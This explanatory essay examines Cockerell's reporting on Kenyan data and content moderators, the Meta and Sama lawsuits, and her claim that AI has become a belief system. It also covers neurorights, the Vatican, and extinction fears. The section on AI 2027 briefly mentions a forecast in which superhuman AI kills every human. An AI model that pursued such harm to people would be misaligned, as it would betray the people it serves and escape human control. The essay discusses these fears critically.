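Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 data workers in several African countries. They found short-term contracts, wages below national averages, routine overwork and pressure to keep quiet, with similar patterns across companies. The union helped write the questions to suit its organising goals, and 81 people cannot represent an industry that the study traces to 43 countries. Still, the results suggest that Cockerell's three workers were not isolated cases.

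The study also warns that describing data workers as "invisible", or their jobs as "dirty work", can undermine their campaign for recognition as skilled professionals. Cockerell uses both expressions, the second in her title. Oyange told her that he was fed up with being invisible, so he may object less to the word than to the situation. But the union members who worked on the study, including Oyange, all have university degrees, whereas her article concentrates on recruitment from the slums.

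AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) adds detail about the targets that Oyange mentioned. Workers in Kenya described software that scored their speed, accuracy and idle time, and said managers used the scores to decide bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Some had spent months "on the bench", unpaid but still on call. A moderator from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, had to make quick decisions about ambiguous posts on the war in his own region, and said this hurt his bonuses. The organisation collected these accounts through private Telegram and WhatsApp groups and does not state how many people took part, so the accounts don't show how common these experiences are.

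### The lawsuit and the charge of colonisation

Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer for more than 180 moderators suing Sama and Meta, makes the broadest argument in Cockerell's article. She believes that companies benefit from recruiting in poor areas because desperate people are less likely to complain, since an employer can threaten to return them to poverty. She calls the result "a new form of colonization", in which foreign companies extract labour and put too little back through wages, care, training or investment in the local economy.

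The comparison depends on how much the workers and the country gain. Sama says it has lifted nearly 70,000 people out of poverty in sub-Saharan Africa, and both Chimwani and Felix at first found that a regular wage improved their lives. Mutemi answers that a job does not lift people out of poverty if it leaves them too ill to work again. Some of the people AlgorithmWatch interviewed had spent years in data work without gaining a qualification that other employers would recognise, which supports her point about training. However, Mutemi is arguing for her clients, and neither she nor Cockerell gives figures for what Kenya gains or loses overall. The workers in both later surveys want better conditions rather than an end to the jobs.

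There are two main employment cases. Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) reports that Meta decided in January 2023 to close the moderation centre Sama ran for it in Nairobi, and that 183 moderators brought the second case that March. The moderators say they lost their jobs unfairly after asking for better conditions, and that Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Other sources count 185 or 187 moderators.

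Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it was not based in the country and did not employ the moderators. A judge disagreed and held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software. Settlement talks failed in October 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go to trial in Kenya, but it did not decide whether the moderators' accusations were true.

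If the moderators win, technology companies could become liable in Kenya for what happens inside their contractors' offices. Supporters told TIME this would protect workers, while opponents feared it would drive foreign employers away. The Kenyan government has sided with the employers. In late 2024 it proposed a bill that would make outsourcing companies alone responsible for their employees' claims, so moderators could sue Sama but not Meta. President William Ruto told Sama's representative at a public meeting that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Meta has denied lobbying for the bill, according to *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a research group that studies corporate power. Sama's layoffs in 2026 show how many jobs in Nairobi depended on one client, but they do not prove that the lawsuits drove Meta away.

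In February 2026, the court postponed its rulings in the cases. Kiana Monique Arendse, one of the moderators, said the long dispute had made it harder for her to find work and support her family (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026). In April, the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination over her statement that the company had no part in hiring or firing moderators. It also summoned witnesses for Sama and refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. The moderators were then waiting for a hearing date, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

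They were still seeking redress in November 2026, more than three years after they sued. That month the Oversight Lab, which Mutemi directs, called for compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

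## Her argument that AI has become a belief system

Cockerell made this argument most directly in *Captured: how Silicon Valley is building a future we never chose*, an essay Coda Story published in 2025. She develops it through scenes and interviews, but it rests on four premises: technology leaders talk about AI in religious terms, they probably mean what they say, people who worship a technology find it hard to discuss limits on it, and the people who will have to live with the results have had no say. She concludes that the public should "reclaim our destiny" while it still can.

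Cockerell uses "belief system" to mean a set of convictions with prophets, promises of salvation and demands for devotion. The definition does not require belief in the supernatural, and quite a few political movements would meet it.

### What the builders told her

Her clearest examples are public statements by famous men. Elon Musk has talked of a "digital God". Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who is trying to avoid death, said in 2025, "We are creating God in the form of superintelligence."

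The people she and Wylie interviewed in San Francisco were less well known and mostly less grand. Jeremy Nixon founded AGI House, a shared home for AI workers, and hoped that brain implants would let every human "know everything that's known". Kyle Morris, who also lived there, called himself "basically a brain with limbs". He took many different supplements, hoping to live until people can merge with machines. Andrew Cote, an engineering physicist, imagined a city full of gardens where people raised their children together.

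Only some of this sounds like religion. Nixon compared his aim to the purpose of the education system, and town planners have wanted garden cities like Cote's for more than a century. Cockerell also heard of a group that met on Sundays for an "AI séance", using AI to try to call up the dead. The group refused to let her attend, so her account is secondhand.

Other observers have noticed the same language. The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) draws on a scholar's interviews in Silicon Valley and compares attitudes to AI with animism, the belief that spirits inhabit the material world. On this view, people will bargain with an AI too complex to understand, as others have bargained with spirits. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* gives the example of Way of the Future, a church that a former Google engineer created to worship AI.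 Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement and now opposes it, calls it a "secular religion". Cockerell interviewed Torres, so Torres's agreement with her is not independent support.

Cockerell thinks people are too quick to dismiss AI leaders' most extreme statements as exaggeration or marketing. Avital Balwit, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to dismiss them. In TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), she describes "building God" as a running joke that nobody means literally. Balwit takes the moral stakes of her work seriously but wants clearer guidance. She writes, "I still find myself wanting to pray," which suggests that she misses religion more than that she has found one in AI.

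Actions are better evidence of sincerity than words. Johnson has injected himself with his son's blood plasma and takes more than 100 supplements a day, so he very likely believes what he says. But grand claims also help founders raise money. If those claims are only sales talk, the public is dealing with hype, and comparing them to a faith does not help much.

### Who should set the limits

Judy Estrin, who helped build the early internet, told Cockerell that people who worship innovation, or anything else, "can't take a step back" from it, which leaves them unable to think about guardrails. She feared that this left leaders vulnerable to "techno populists" who insist there is only one way forward.

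At a barbecue in Cupertino, Cockerell met Alan Boehme, who had been chief technology officer at some very large companies and now invested in AI startups. He did not want many guardrails on AI and worried that governments, especially in Europe, would over-regulate it. He wanted to start from how the technology could benefit society. Cockerell asked whether elected governments should make these decisions rather than the guests at the barbecue. "You sound like you're from Sweden," he replied. He said the United States had a Constitution and was not based on "everybody being equal and holding people back".

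There is a stronger case for Boehme's position than this reply suggests. Early rules can block useful products before anyone knows their value, and large companies can often afford to comply when startups cannot. A constitution protects people from some decisions of an elected majority. But the US Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, so elected politicians still have a say, and Boehme did not tell her who else should decide. He stood to gain from light regulation as an investor, which is a reason to check his argument but not to reject it.

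But nothing he said was religious. Someone with no reverence for AI could object to regulation in the same words, as people in banking and the car industry have done. The investor Peter Thiel fits Estrin's theory much better. According to a May 2026 report cited by the newsletter Creative Good, Thiel suggested in closed-door talks that calls to regulate AI could be the work of the Antichrist.

Cockerell's claim that nobody asked the public has a stronger basis. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, told her and Wylie that everyone would be exposed to the risks, even a farmer who had nothing to do with AI, so he thought everyone should share in the benefits. The interview, *Finding meaning in human lives*, appeared under her byline on 3 November 2025 and is on Coda Story's *Artificial intelligence* page.

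She is less specific about how the public could take back the decision. In the essay, she says the first step is "simply to pay attention". She goes further in her introduction to the Bostrom interview. There she reports that more than 53,000 people had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and suggests that the call could be the start of organised political resistance.

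Her article of 12 December 2025 on Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows a government using its power. One survey found that 78% of Australians supported the ban. She also reports its drawbacks, including the personal data that users must hand over to prove their age. Australia had held back from tougher rules on AI because it hoped for economic growth. Voters who take back the decision may therefore still choose the technology.

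### The Vatican as a rival

Coda Story published Cockerell's *Pope Francis's final warning* on 25 April 2025, four days after Francis died. In it, she argued that the Vatican understood AI better than most politicians did, because its centuries of experience with faith, symbols and power enabled it to recognise a competing belief system.

She cites the Rome Call for AI Ethics, published in February 2020, in which the Pontifical Academy for Life asked for AI that serves and protects people and the environment. She also cites *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, in which the Vatican warned, in her summary, that people were in danger of worshipping AI as a god or an idol.

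The original passage, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, is subtler. The Vatican argues that as society drifts away from religion, some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or appear to. But AI is made by human minds, trained on human material and maintained by human labour, so anyone who worships it is really worshipping humanity. This warning applies to ordinary users at least as much as to founders. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised the same worry on a 2025 Coda Story panel, where she described daily messages from people who believed they were in relationships with sentient AI gods.

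Cockerell returned to the subject after the election of Leo XIV, in *The Vatican challenges AI's god complex* (16 May 2025). Molly Kinder, who researches AI and labour at the Brookings Institution, told Coda Story that the Church believes work makes people more human, while Silicon Valley is racing to replace workers. This contrast is the best support for calling the two belief systems competitors, because they disagree about the purpose of human life.

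Pope Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, in late May 2026. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, he called for AI to be "disarmed" and regulated in the service of humanity. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*, reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside Leo at the Vatican. Olah acknowledged that AI companies' incentives can conflict with doing the right thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately said that AI leaders, himself included, should not decide the technology's future.

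These remarks support Cockerell's conclusion, but they fit badly with her picture of prophets who will not accept limits. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026) reports a more cynical explanation from an Atlantic article on the Vatican's private conferences with technologists, which began in 2016. According to the article, technology leaders could repair their reputations by attending, while the Church could regain some of its lost influence.

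The Church is an awkward ally for someone who wants the public to decide, because the public does not elect the pope. Its record on technology is also mixed, as the Georgian bishop Rusudan Gotsiridze admitted to Cockerell. She said believers had once feared printing, vaccines and computers, and had been raising false alarms for centuries. She was close to doing the same over AI, but she was not sure.

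### Protecting the brain

The engineers' hope of wiring knowledge into people's heads led Cockerell to interview Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, and Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer. Both want legal limits on that technology. Coda Story published the interview, *Who owns the rights to your brain?*, in 2025.

Yuste's team trained mice to lick a spout whenever they saw a pattern of bars on a screen. The researchers used one laser to record which neurons in the visual cortex responded to the pattern, and a second to switch those neurons on again when the screen did not show it. The mice licked as if they had seen the bars. Yuste told Cockerell that he was ecstatic in the lab, but then went home, realised that people would one day be able to do this to each other, and did not sleep. The Star's *Out of my mind* (2021), a Reuters report, also describes the experiment as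 a turning point for him.

In 2017 he brought experts together at Columbia, 25 of them according to Columbia Magazine, and they proposed five "neurorights":

- mental privacy, so that nobody decodes a person's brain activity without consent
- mental integrity, so that nobody alters a person's identity or consciousness
- free will, so that people's actions remain their own
- fair and equal access to technology that enhances the brain
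- protection from bias and discrimination

Genser explained that most privacy laws do not cover brain data because they protect biological and biometric information, while neural signals are electrical. He and Yuste worked with Colorado on an amendment to its privacy act that defines neural data and protects it as sensitive information. Genser called the amendment the first of its kind.

This is a more practical answer than reclaiming our destiny, because it is specific about the data, the danger and the law that has to change. Yuste is also a counterexample to Estrin, because he was thrilled by his own invention and started work on guardrails soon afterwards.

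### Eight promises and their catches

Cockerell's fullest list of the supposed religion's doctrines is in *The future according to Silicon Valley's prophets*, which Coda Story published on 8 December 2025. She names people who hold each belief and adds a "catch" to all but one of the beliefs.

| Belief | People she names | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| We'll live in utopia | Bezos, Kurzweil, Musk | What would people do all day? |
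| We'll live forever | Johnson, Thiel | Only those who can pay |
| We're all going to die | Musk, Kokotajlo, effective altruists | None, though rich survivalists are building bunkers |
| We'll never have to work again | Altman, Zuckerberg, Blania | People would depend on handouts and could not strike |
| Nation states will disappear | Srinivasan, Thiel, Andreessen | Private enclaves would serve clients, not citizens |
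| We'll spread into the stars | Musk, Bezos, Branson | Only some could go, or stay |
| We'll have all human knowledge in our brains | Musk, Johnson | People without implants could become an underclass |
| Technology will fix climate change | Page, Musk, Gates | Cooling the planet artificially could go badly wrong |

The list is a hard test for the religious comparison, because most of the catches concern money and power and would be just as strong without any mention of God. Several also assume that the promise will come true. For example, the catch that only the rich will live for centuries matters only if someone actually will, and Cockerell does not examine how likely that is.

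The eight beliefs she describes do not obviously form a single creed. Musk appears under five of them, but a person could easily expect technology to fix the climate without wanting to abolish governments or move to Mars.

Some of the believers also criticise their own visions. The warning about unequal lifespans comes from Morris, who expected a class divide and "a civil war of some sort". The question about what people would do in utopia comes from Bostrom. Since Cockerell got both points from believers, their devotion does not seem to have stopped them from thinking about the drawbacks.

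She does have evidence that the promises already affect people who did not choose them. In Kenya she looked at World, a project that paid people about $50 a month in return for scans of their irises. Crowds queued at shopping malls to sign up. They agreed to the exchange, but people who need $50 cannot easily refuse it.

### The fear of extinction

"We're all going to die" is the one fear in a list of promises. Cockerell describes San Francisco as having two camps, one expecting AI to make people immortal and the other expecting it to kill them, with some people in both. Listing the fear with the promises makes it look like another article of faith.

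Her example is AI 2027, which she calls "a piece of science fiction" that ends with the death of every human. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three other authors. They described it as their best guess about how superhuman AI might develop, based on trends, war games, expert feedback and their earlier forecasting. AI 2027 also has a second ending, in which the developers slow down and humanity survives. "Science fiction" is a fair name for the form, since it is a story set in the future, but it leaves out that the authors meant it as a forecast.

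Many leading AI researchers and developers share the fear. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Cockerell wrote in November 2025 that Bostrom's concerns had "become urgent". Five weeks later she listed much the same concern among the prophets' beliefs, without explaining how seriously readers should take it.

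The two camps also want opposite things from governments. Outside Meta, Cockerell met protesters chanting "Pause AI because we don't want to die!" They were asking for restraint, as she does, while Boehme wanted governments not to interfere. This difference matters more to the question of who should control AI than the camps' shared interest in the apocalypse.

In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the philosopher Torres argues that both sides ultimately want humanity to re-engineer itself and colonise space, and disagree mainly about timing. Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the community in question, finds it dishonest to group the two sides together. Brennan points out that the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. Brennan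 concedes some overlap, and compares the two sides to rival kinds of Lutheran.

### Faith or forecast

A view can resemble a religion and still be true. People can hold a true belief with fervour, and a prediction of catastrophe may be right even if it sounds like the Book of Revelation. Anyone can also make the comparison. After an attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026, Andreessen called the people who warn of extinction an "apocalypse cult", according to Religion News Service. He was using Cockerell's comparison against people who want AI regulated.

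Her best reply is that her argument holds even if the beliefs are true. If a few wealthy people sincerely expect to replace human work, or humanity itself, and are spending heavily to do it, everyone else has a claim to be consulted whether or not they succeed. Democracies let people hold a faith without letting them impose it on their neighbours. The resemblance to religion also gives outsiders a reason to check the evidence carefully, because people who badly want to live forever may be too easily persuaded that they can.

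Gotsiridze suggested a way to tell a forecast from a statement of faith. She grew up hearing preachers give the exact date of the Second Coming, and when the date passed they were frustrated but "they carry on calculating". A forecaster whose date passes without the predicted event should explain the mistake and change the method. AI 2027 gives dates, so readers can apply that test to it.

Progress in AI has also made some of these beliefs easier to test. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

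People who expect superintelligence can now cite actual results, though none of these results amounts to superintelligence. Cockerell's question about who should decide is therefore more pressing than when she put it to Boehme. The other promises have gained much less support. A machine that proves theorems may speed up medical research, but it is not evidence that Morris will merge with a computer or that Johnson will live forever.
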